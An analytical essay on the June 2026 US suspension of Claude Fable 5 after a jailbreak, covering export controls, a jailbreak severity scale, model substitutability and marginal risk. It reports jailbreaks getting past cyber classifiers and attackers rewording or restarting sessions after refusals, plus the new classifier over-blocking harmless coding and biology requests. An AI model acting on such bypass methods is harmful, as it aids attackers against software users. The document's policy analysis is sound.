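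## The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the question of whether cheap models can match expensive ones became part of a dispute between Anthropic and the US government over Claude Fable 5, then the company's best public model.

### One model, two products

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. The same day, it released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing. Fable's protections against cyberattacks include classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block any that look dangerous. Anthropic deliberately set them to block many harmless requests too, because a filter that blocks only obvious attacks would miss some subtler ones.

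"The model's capability" can therefore mean either what the underlying model can do, most of which is available to users of Mythos 5, or what an ordinary customer can get from Fable 5 while the safeguards work. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model, and that Fable 5 gives attackers no unique help. Both claims can be true only while the safeguards work.

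A jailbreak is a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. A "universal" jailbreak unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour, while a narrow one unlocks a single kind. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the US government, Britain's AISI and several private organisations had spent thousands of hours in total helping to test Fable's safeguards before the release. None of the testers had found a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic expected that someone eventually would.

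### The directive of 12 June

Within days, researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak that led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, promptly told Anthropic. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the government learned of the jailbreak almost by accident, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else. They sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber abilities of all the leading models, including those from other companies.

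According to an Anthropic source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), the government called at 1 p.m. the next day and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic didn't do so, and at 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordering it not to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no reason for the restrictions, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

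American users lost access too, although the order didn't mention them. Under US export law, giving a foreigner controlled technology inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a "deemed export". According to the law firm Steptoe, Anthropic would have needed licences covering every foreign national who used the models, including its own employees. The company had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone, though its other models stayed on sale.

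Peter Swire, a cybersecurity professor and former White House adviser, told Scientific American in *The U.S. restricted Anthropic's powerful Fable model* that he thought the administration had wanted all along to block use by Americans as well, and that export control was only the legal tool.

The directive's legal basis was new and possibly weak. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

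### Eighteen days under export control

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday the talks had stalled.

During the suspension, customers could still use Opus 4.8 or a competitor's model. The Chinese developer Z.ai drew some of the attention by releasing GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, while Fable was offline. *Fable 5 is back* (2026), by the security training company Immersive Labs, reports that Z.ai's share price rose 30% and that Chinese developers treated the suspension as a marketing victory. It gives no figures for how many customers switched. A share price reflects what investors expect, and a good new model might have raised it even without the suspension. Anyone who did replace Fable with GLM-5.2 probably noticed the difference on long tasks, because GLM-5.2 did less well on those than on narrow tasks in AISI's July tests.

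Dozens of security experts and executives signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, because defenders had lost their best tools. Scientific American reports that Mozilla, for example, used Mythos Preview to find 271 vulnerabilities that it fixed in one version of Firefox, while earlier work with Opus 4.6 had found 22 security-sensitive bugs in a previous version. The two searches may have differed in effort as well as in model. The example is also better evidence of what defenders lost with Mythos than of what they lost with Fable, whose filters already blocked a good deal of security work.

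On 26 June Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return for a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the list covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Anthropic's own foreign employees also regained access. Fable 5 stayed offline, so the version with fewer safeguards came back first. This makes sense if the government mainly cared about who could use the underlying model, because it knew who all the approved users were. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

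Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

### Anthropic's comparison

While the models were offline, Anthropic gave the tasks in Amazon's report to other models. It published the results on the day the controls ended.

| Model | Found the same vulnerabilities | Reproduced the one exploit demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Yes | Yes |
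| GPT-5.5 | Yes | Yes |
| Kimi K2.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Not stated | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Not stated | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Not stated | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 | Not stated | Yes |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Not stated | Yes |

Haiku 4.5 cost $1 and $5 per million input and output tokens, a tenth of Fable 5's $10 and $50.

On these items, the jailbroken Fable 5 therefore let its user do nothing that other available tools didn't already allow. The evidence on finding the vulnerabilities is a little weaker, because Anthropic doesn't say whether Haiku could do it. Anthropic names three other models that could and says there were more.

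The comparison doesn't show that the models match in general. Anthropic didn't publish how many attempts each model needed, what help it received or how many false alarms it raised, the same gaps that made AISLE's April tests hard to interpret. The demonstration also can't show how much better Fable 5 is than Haiku 4.5 at harder tasks, because all eight models reproduced it.

The comparison also doesn't show what a broader jailbreak would release. Anthropic classed this one as minor because it had unlocked only behaviour that the filters block as a precaution. Its account of that behaviour changed somewhat over the 18 days. On 12 June the company described a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. On 30 June it also acknowledged the exploit code, but still called the work routine and defensive. In July Anthropic published a list of what Fable's filters should stop, which puts exploit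 development in the high-risk group. That classification is compatible with calling the work routine if the code only proved that a flaw was real, which defenders often need to do. Outsiders can't check this without seeing the code.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and had seen the report, agreed with Anthropic. She told Axios that the government's response was far out of proportion to the findings. In her view, the model had given the kind of help that defenders need from every AI model. Anthropic had chosen to show her the report, but hers is still the most informed independent opinion that is public.

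The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in its commentary *Who pulls the plug* (2026), sees a contradiction in Anthropic's position. Anthropic had promoted its Mythos models as exceptionally dangerous, then defended Fable by arguing that a jailbreak of it gave no meaningful advantage over other public models. Most of the contradiction disappears when the two meanings of capability are separated, because the first claim is about the underlying model and the second is about what one jailbreak got out of it. But the distinction also shows how much Anthropic was relying on the safeguards, which it had itself said would probably fail one day.

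### The government's case

Anthropic made the argument about other models to officials on 12 June, before the letter arrived, but did not persuade them. An administration official told Axios that the government did not regard other models as national security threats because they did not exceed the level Mythos had set.

This is a reasonable answer to the comparison. A jailbreak of Haiku 4.5 can release only Haiku's abilities, which anyone can already buy, while the same jailbreak of Fable 5 might release the abilities that had led Anthropic to keep Mythos off the market. A list of easy tasks that both models can do doesn't show how dangerous the jailbreak would be on Fable. But the argument holds only if the jailbreak also works on harder tasks, and officials offered no public evidence that it did.

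David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, gave the fullest public defence of the order. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports that, according to Sacks, the government first asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and issued the order "reluctantly" after he refused. Sacks also pointed out that Anthropic had wanted Mythos regulated as a cyberweapon, and found it hard to see how a jailbreak that let people operate such a weapon could not be serious.

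Anthropic and the administration disagree about how much time and information the company had before the order. A source on Anthropic's side told Axios that the 1 p.m. call came with no details of the threat, and that the government had known about the release in advance and raised no objection. An administration official said that talks had begun early that morning and lasted for hours. Both sides agree that the government made a request before issuing an order, and that Anthropic kept the model online. Even by the official's account, the company had less than a day to respond, and the eventual fix took more than two weeks.

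Other worries had built up before the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, report that the government had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and that Anthropic later said it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of them, a South Korean telecoms company, of having ties to China. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. The news site Semafor also reported a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the White House never raised this suspicion in their talks about the jailbreak.

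Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, defended the decision before a congressional committee in July. S&P Global (2026) quotes Kessler as saying the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". When asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to CAISI, the government's testing centre. But Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If the researchers did think this of the old safeguards, their view is hard to reconcile with an emergency order issued because those safeguards had failed.

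The government lifted the controls in exchange for several promises from Anthropic. DW reports from Lutnick's letter of 30 June that Anthropic would look for and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for its present and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if the company broke its promises. Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to new models that advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and a large amount of computing power for joint research. These promises go well beyond repairing one jailbreak, because they cover both the abilities of future models and the effectiveness of their safeguards.

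### The cost of the fix

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and Opus 4.8 answers instead.

Opus 4.8, the replacement model, is one of the models that found the same vulnerabilities and reproduced the exploit demonstration, so a user who triggers the filter may get much the same result from it unless its own safeguards stop the request. This is consistent with Anthropic's view that the behaviour was harmless. The filter still makes it harder to use the same technique to reach abilities that only Fable has.

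Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, though it gave no figures. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports complaints within days of the relaunch that coding was more restricted and that the model refused basic biology questions. A customer whose coding request goes to Opus 4.8 gets a weaker model for the kind of work many people buy Fable to do.

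### A scale for jailbreaks

The dispute lasted as long as it did partly because there was no agreed way to rate how severe a jailbreak is. Anthropic began drafting a rating system with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and in July published an early version that scores jailbreaks on four criteria.

| Criterion | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Other tools can already do the same | Expert-level results with severe consequences |
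| Breadth | On how many kinds of target or task does it work? | A single vulnerability | Many different attacks |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort does it take to turn it into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain it? | Months of specialist work | Already public |

The sum of the scores determines the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors can raise the result if they think the formula understates the danger, but they can't lower it.

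Capability gain matters most because a score of zero ends the assessment at CJS-0, regardless of the other three scores. Output quality also counts. If a jailbroken model mixes real and false findings that only an expert can tell apart, the score falls because the attacker still needs that expertise.

The score also depends on the date, because it takes into account what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw that became public in December 2021 and affected very widely used software. If a jailbroken model had found it then, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been high. A model that finds it today scores zero, because every security scanner detects it.

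The Amazon jailbreak was a CJS-0 by this standard, if Anthropic's evidence is right. Immersive Labs argues that it would have scored poorly on every criterion, including ease of weaponisation. That seems wrong, because Anthropic told officials that the jailbreak was relatively simple, and a simple technique scores high on ease. The rating would still be CJS-0, because the assessment would have stopped before reaching that criterion.

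That stopping rule is also a weakness. If researchers demonstrate a powerful jailbreak only on easy tasks, assessors who consider only the demonstration will score the capability gain as zero and never assess its breadth. The government's worry about Fable was of this kind. To answer it, someone has to try the jailbreak on tasks that other models can't do, and the draft would be better if it required this test before a score of zero.

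The alternatives can also improve quickly. A jailbreak that unlocked all of Mythos 5's capabilities would have scored very high in June. In December, AISI found Kimi K3.1 Pro comparable to Mythos 5 at attacking simulated networks, so by then the same jailbreak might have given attackers little extra help with that kind of attack.

*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), which the Washington think tank CNAS published four days before the controls ended, proposes a rather similar scale. One of its four criteria, "unlocks", ranges from abilities that are already available to ones that could cause severe harm otherwise out of reach. Another measures whether a jailbreak works only for a single question or also for long agent tasks. The proposals differ more in who does the testing. CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to reproduce each reported jailbreak and try it on models from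 across the industry, whereas in June the only detailed public comparison came from the company whose model was off the market.

Anthropic's initial group did not include OpenAI, an omission that Fortune (2026) took as a possible sign of distrust between the two companies. On 10 November, Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI helped to found, had since proposed a rating system that also covers capability gain, scope and ease of use. The system is modelled on CVSS, which security teams already use to rank software flaws. Like Anthropic's draft, it was a proposal that developers had no obligation to use.

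## When restricting one model reduces access, and when it does not

Anthropic defended Fable 5 with the more general argument that restricting one model achieves nothing if people can do the same things with another. Four days before the government lifted its controls, Uren (2026) took that argument further in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. Uren called keeping dangerous models away from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and urged governments to prepare for a world in which everyone has a model as good as Mythos 5 on their desk.

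The argument needs four premises.

1. Another model has the capability, at the level the user needs.
2. The people the restriction is aimed at can get that model.
3. Switching to it costs them little.
4. Denying people the capability was the restriction's only benefit.

Access, switching costs and the substitute's quality are all matters of degree, and their effects multiply:

share of successful use removed = 1 − (share of users who can get a substitute × share of those who switch × substitute's success rate relative to the original)

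If each of the three factors is 90%, the restriction still removes 27% of successful use. The table uses invented figures to show how much the result can vary.

| Situation | Can get a substitute | Switch to it | Relative success | Use removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many models have the skill | 98% | 98% | 100% | 4% |
| Only one model has the skill | 98% | 98% | 0% | 100% |
| Two closed models have it, and a rule covers one | 95% | 90% | 95% | 19% |
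| Two closed models have it, and a rule covers both | 5% | 90% | 95% | 96% |

### Common skills and rare ones

Many models can now break into a poorly maintained website. Uren describes a young man in Addis Ababa who used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to hack at least 14 companies. His prompts were vague, and the models supplied most of the technique. Uren thinks the man could now do as well with Qwen 3.6, which runs on a user's own machine. Nobody has repeated the attacks with Qwen, but if Uren is right, withdrawing both closed models now would hardly slow him down.

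Restricting a model reduces access to a skill when no other model has that skill. In April 2026, only Mythos Preview had completed AISI's 32-step simulated attack, so Anthropic's decision not to sell the model kept that skill from everyone outside Project Glasswing. GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview within weeks, but ordinary customers would still have had to get past its safeguards to get the same result.

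In other cases, only a few developers have models with a given skill, and all of them keep their best models closed. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said that the public faced no immediate threat. They did not publish their methods or say whether they had found the same weaknesses.

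Both companies therefore had a model with the capability, but the public had access to neither. If one company had released its model without safeguards, the other's restrictions would no longer have kept the capability from the public. So each company has a reason to hold back, even though the other has a similar model.

Cryptography also shows why restricting a model may not be enough. Once someone publishes an attack method, others may be able to use it without the model that found it. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore restricted access to the findings as well as tightening security around their most capable models.

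Anthropic had been more open in July, when it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). Its researchers used Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and to find a new attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use, so publishing them carried much less risk.

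### Who can get the substitute

A government that restricts one closed model can also restrict its closed competitors. Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*, writes that the US government limited access to OpenAI's models after forcing Anthropic's off the market in June. This is a passing remark in a newsletter, so it is weak evidence that the government did so.

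Eight models reproduced the exploit demonstration in Anthropic's comparison. Seven were closed, so officials could in principle have withdrawn them all. But people could already download the weights of the eighth, Kimi K2.7, so officials could no longer have cut off access to the demonstrated skill.

Someone who can download a model may not be able to run it. Kimi K3.1 Pro needs about twenty of the accelerators in the earlier example, which together would rent for $60 an hour. A state or an organised criminal group can easily pay that. Someone with less money can buy tokens from a company that hosts the model. A government can order hosts in its own country to check their customers, but not hosts elsewhere.

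People can also get around restrictions on closed models. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) found attackers using illegal resellers, who sell access to a hosted model's API to people the developer may never have approved. A rule against selling to certain people only works if the seller knows who its customers are, and in June Anthropic didn't know its customers' nationality.

So a restriction can stop some of its targets but not others. Withdrawing a hosted model may stop a careless amateur with no other account, but a foreign intelligence service will have several ways around it.

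### How buyers switch

The best evidence on switching between models comes from ordinary business customers. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studies API use on Microsoft's Azure cloud and on OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to hundreds of models through a single interface.

In some ways these customers switched readily. The most-used model on OpenRouter typically lost the top spot within a few months, and Anthropic, Google and xAI each led the market at some point in 2025. The ten most popular models in December had only 20% of the market four months earlier, and none of them existed ten months earlier.

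But customers also passed up large savings. Open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models with similar benchmark scores, yet processed less than 30% of the tokens. More than half of firms used only one model in a given month. Most firms that used several sent over 90% of their work to one, which Demirer and colleagues interpret as firms trying out the others rather than relying on them.

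Customers reacted only modestly to price, even when they could get the same open-weight model from many other companies. In the preferred estimates, a 10% price rise cut a host's sales of the model by only a little more than 10% in the short run.

These data show what customers do when switching is optional. A firm that ignores a cheaper model for months may still switch in an afternoon if its usual model becomes unavailable, so switching would probably be easier during a suspension than the data suggest. New versions of Anthropic's Sonnet took most of their use from older versions of Sonnet and little from other companies' models, so many Fable customers would presumably have moved to Opus.

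According to *Up the Stack*, an essay on the economics of AI, the leading models are largely undifferentiated and switching costs are low, though customers may become more locked in later. The claim about switching costs fits short, self-contained requests better than agent work. A company with a large harness has to retest it when it switches models, and Vidoc's experiment showed that a harness that works with one strong model can fail with another.

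In a 2026 version of the market study, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis also report a discount of about 90% on open-weight models. By the end of October 2026, closed developers had released so many cheap models that open-weight models were rarely the best buy. The discount may therefore be a poor guide to how much switching would save now.

### How attackers switch

Unlike businesses, attackers have no use for a support contract, and they benefit from a model that refuses less.

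On 24 November 2026, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers used harnesses originally designed for testing security, such as Artex, with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The harnesses exploited only known kinds of weakness, but they worked faster and more thoroughly than people, learned from failures immediately and cost little to run. They were also easy to detect, and the NCSC thought ordinary good practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen.

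The security company CrowdStrike tracks dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents. Its analyst Eric Loui said many of these groups did well enough with older models whose safeguards are easy to overcome (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). If the model refused, they started a new session and tried again. In an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the attacker gave only basic instructions, and the agent found and exploited a flaw in 90 minutes.

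Withdrawing a frontier model would do almost nothing to prevent attacks like these. The resellers are slight evidence to the contrary, because some attackers evidently want hosted models even though they could download open ones for free. The hosted models may be better at the job, or stolen access may be cheaper than renting chips.

A good harness probably makes it easier for attackers to switch models. Anthropic analysed how attackers used its models and found that carrying out every stage of an attack no longer required great technical skill. It expects the quality of the harness to distinguish the most dangerous attackers in future. An attacker who already has a good harness can try a new model in it if the old one becomes unavailable.

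### Time for defenders

A restriction can be worthwhile even if everyone eventually gets a substitute, because defenders can use the time before then. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies signed an open letter warning of a "limited window" to strengthen cyber defences. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that the signatories expected the window to last only months.

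How much a delay is worth depends on how fast defenders work. If they close a fixed share of the remaining flaws each month, then

share of flaws still open = (1 − monthly repair rate)^months

| Flaws closed each month | After 1 month | After 3 months | After 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% open | 86% open | 77% open |
| 20% | 80% open | 51% open | 33% open |
| 50% | 50% open | 13% open | 3% open |

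An open-weight model took about five months to match Mythos 5 on the British government's simulated networks. The repair rates are invented. A flaw counts as closed only once users have installed the fix. Installing a fix often takes much longer than writing it, and some old machines never get one.

In September 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing patches at record rates and that attacks had not yet risen to match. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that by November, large technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month. Defenders therefore seem to have had several months to fix vulnerabilities before AI-assisted attacks clearly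 increased. It is unknown how much of that time was due to restrictions on model access, since criminals may just have been slow to adopt the tools.

The benefit of a delay also depends on who keeps access during it. Project Glasswing let defenders use Mythos to search for flaws while the public waited, but the June order at first cut off defenders too.

The cryptography case is a clearer example of useful delay. Post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics, already provide a remedy, but every system still has to be moved over to them. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish moving their own systems several years from now, but are aiming instead for the first half of 2027. They warned that "American labs are not the only research labs", so they can't know how long they have. They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argued that slowing legitimate research won't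 stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. That is a good reason to look for weaknesses early, and researchers can do so while keeping the details private until everyone has switched.

### Cost, skill and monitoring

Making an attack more expensive may do little to deter attackers, because a ransom can bring in far more than the attack costs. A successful attack on AISI's simulated network cost about $42 with Kimi K3.1 Pro. If a restriction forced attackers to use a model that cost ten times as much per success, they would pay about $420.

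Requiring more skill is probably a better deterrent. When Uren wrote in June, open-weight models mainly helped experts work faster and couldn't yet run a whole campaign on request, so withdrawing a stronger model then would have hindered amateurs more than experts. The Argentine attack suggests that this difference was shrinking by November, at least against badly defended targets.

Restricting a model could hinder criminals even though substitutes exist, as police operations against cybercrime have done. Uren describes Operation Endgame, an international effort to shut down the services that criminals use to spread malware. Three of the services it disrupted returned within about three to six months, but criminals had to spend time rebuilding their methods, and some became warier about whom they dealt with. However, taking down a criminal service hurts almost nobody except criminals, whereas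 most of the people who lost Fable 5 were legitimate users.

Losing the ability to monitor attackers can be a reason not to restrict a model. Mishcon de Reya notes that developers see only the misuse of their own models, and that capable attackers may choose open models or other providers to avoid being watched. If a restriction drives attackers from a monitored model to an equally good open one, the developer can no longer monitor them, and they can still do as much as before.

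The benefit of monitoring is less clear. The hacker in Addis Ababa told the models that he was doing authorised security testing. Across more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, he reworded the request and carried on. Logs might help investigators afterwards, but the filters barely hindered him.

Restrictions can also give governments bargaining power. Anthropic made promises about future models in return for permission to sell Fable 5 again, and the government benefited from those promises whether or not Haiku could reproduce one exploit.

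### Marginal risk

Researchers have turned the question of substitutes into a formal test called marginal risk, the extra risk a model creates beyond what existing tools already allow:

marginal risk = expected harm with the model available − expected harm without it

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed a way to assess this in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), a paper on whether to publish model weights. An assessor describes the threat, estimates the existing risk, and considers the existing defences. The assessor then looks for evidence that the model adds to the risk, asks how easily people could defend against the added risk, and states the assumptions and remaining uncertainty. Kapoor and colleagues found that the research available at the time was not good enough to determine how much risk open models added for misuses such as cyberattacks and bioweapons.

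Anthropic's comparison after the Fable jailbreak covers only part of this list, because it doesn't estimate what the jailbreak would add on harder tasks.

Comparing each new model only with the best one already available can hide a large total increase in damage. If each release lets attackers do 4% more damage than the previous best model, every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, but after ten releases attackers can do 48% more damage. Comparing each model with those available on a fixed date shows the total increase.

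Developers' safety frameworks have used both kinds of baseline. In its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks "net new" dangers, meaning those that people could not cause without frontier AI, using only the tools available in, for example, 2021. The same framework lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable protection. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, publicly acknowledge that it was adjusting its safeguards, and judge that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

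Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar provision in 2025, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the risk. Meta's February 2025 framework reserved its highest risk level for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Under such wording, a competitor's release can lower a model's risk rating without any change to the model.

### Foreign availability in export law

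US export law contains an older version of the same test, called foreign availability. Under Part 768 of the Export Administration Regulations, the Commerce Department can assess whether a national security control is ineffective because buyers can get an equivalent item from abroad. The table applies the test's four criteria to Fable 5 in June 2026, with Kimi K2.7 as the possible substitute.

| Criterion | What the department has to establish | Fable 5 and Kimi K2.7 |
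|---|---|---|
| Available in fact | The country makes the item or can obtain it | Met, because anyone could download Kimi |
| Non-US source | The supplier is outside US jurisdiction | Met, because Moonshot is a Chinese company |
| Sufficient quantity | There is enough to make the control ineffective | Probably met, though chips to run the model are limited |
| Comparable quality | The item is similar in function, performance and other relevant ways | Met for the tasks in Amazon's report, doubtful for harder ones |

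Haiku 4.5 was the most striking entry in Anthropic's comparison, but the rule would exclude it and OpenAI's models because both companies are American. This makes sense, since the U.S. government can also control those models. An assessment of marginal risk, by contrast, includes every tool an attacker can use, whoever makes it.

Comparable quality is the hardest criterion to apply to a model. Two machine tools can have the same precision, but two language models may perform equally well on short tasks and very differently on long ones. Kimi K2.7 was comparable to Fable 5 if the controlled item is the ability to find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, but not if it is the whole model. By December a company could have made a much stronger case that Mythos 5 had a comparable alternative, because Kimi K3.1 Pro had performed about as well on simulated attacks.

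Companies can submit evidence of foreign availability themselves. A finding in their favour doesn't always end the export control, because the President can keep it for national security reasons while the government negotiates with other countries to cut off the supply. Negotiation might work for a machine that only two countries make. It can't recall model weights that people have already downloaded, but it might persuade another government to stop the next release.

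It is unclear whether this procedure would cover an order like June's, which was a letter to a single company. The criteria are still useful for checking loose claims that an equivalent is available somewhere.

### If everyone points to everyone else

Even if no developer would change anything by withholding its model alone, all of them withholding their models together may make a difference. Suppose two companies sell equally dangerous models, and either model alone is enough to make a wave of attacks possible. The attacks cost each company 4 in damage to its business, and withholding its model costs a company 3 in lost sales. With these invented figures, a company's results are as follows.

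| | The other company sells | The other company withholds |
|---|---|---|
| It sells | −4 | −4 |
| It withholds | −7 | −3 |

If each company expects the other to sell, both will sell and lose 4 each, although each would lose only 3 if both withheld. In this example, it would be enough for each company to trust the other's promise to withhold, because neither gains by selling once the other has stopped. If lost sales cost 5 instead of 3, each company would sell whatever the other did. People outside the companies would bear much of the harm, and preventing it would take an enforced rule.

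In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes the "intense competitive pressure" on each company and country not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI development across the industry. In September, Amodei warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom. Parekh reports that on the day the essay appeared, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei's call to slow down. Their agreement shows that a joint rule might be possible, but a company can abandon a public position much more easily than it can disregard a law.

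A joint rule covering the closed models of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google leaves customers with no equally strong American model to switch to. It doesn't cover Chinese open-weight models, so an American rule on its own would restrict access to a capability for only about as long as those models take to catch up.

### Restricting a capability instead of a model

The other reply is to restrict a dangerous capability in every model that has it, and keep selling access to the rest of each model. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI chose a version of this for GPT-6 Astra, releasing the model broadly but limiting its strongest cybersecurity capabilities to trusted testers at first. Anthropic and OpenAI are similarly adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

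A general rule of this kind would have avoided one oddity of the June order, which named two Anthropic models but not comparable models from competitors. It would apply to any model that passed a given test, including a competitor's model released a month later. Ordinary customers would also lose less, because most of them don't need the restricted skill.

Harmful use is hard to separate from useful work. Uren argues that legitimate security testing and criminal hacking look the same unless the developer knows what the user intends. Checking who the user is helps, which is why access for trusted testers is central to these schemes, but it excludes small organisations that can't easily prove they are trustworthy. Fable's filters, which relied on the request alone, also blocked harmless coding.

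Filters and user checks don't last on an open-weight model. Moonshot tried to keep hacking skill out of Kimi K3.1 Pro during training, but much of it remained.

The threshold also has to rise once an open-weight model passes the test, because the rule then keeps restricting legitimate customers of closed models while denying attackers very little. But raising it too early is a mistake, because a few matching scores on short tasks don't show that the open model can do the same damage.

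### Delaying training

In November 2026, Anthropic restricted its next model before training it. Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended) and the security of its weights. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's view that six weeks is "very substantial" when leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

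In response to Amodei, the forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect a much smaller effect on the wider world. They estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or about 5% to 7% of the six weeks (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Anthropic's smaller experiments and its competitors' work continue during the delay, so most of the lost time probably doesn't push back the date when some company first builds a dangerous system.

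The same reasoning about substitutes applies to development as well as sales. One company's pause does little if another soon reaches the same point. Lifland argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China, and would therefore probably require an international agreement.

A finished model that a company withholds from release can still leak, and the company can still use it to speed up research on its next model. Delaying training delays both risks. To reduce the research risk, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making AI more capable. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers this hopelessly inadequate. Even over the six further generations that Häggström supposes for the sake of argument, the waits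 would total only 84 days.

Withholding a finished model has an advantage for defence over delaying its training, because the developer can give the finished model to trusted organisations that look for flaws and repair them. Withholding can also keep a capability from the public for months if no other available model has it. This is consistent with the 2-to-3-day estimate, which concerns when dangerous capabilities first exist. Most people can't use a capability until someone sells access to it or publishes the model's weights.
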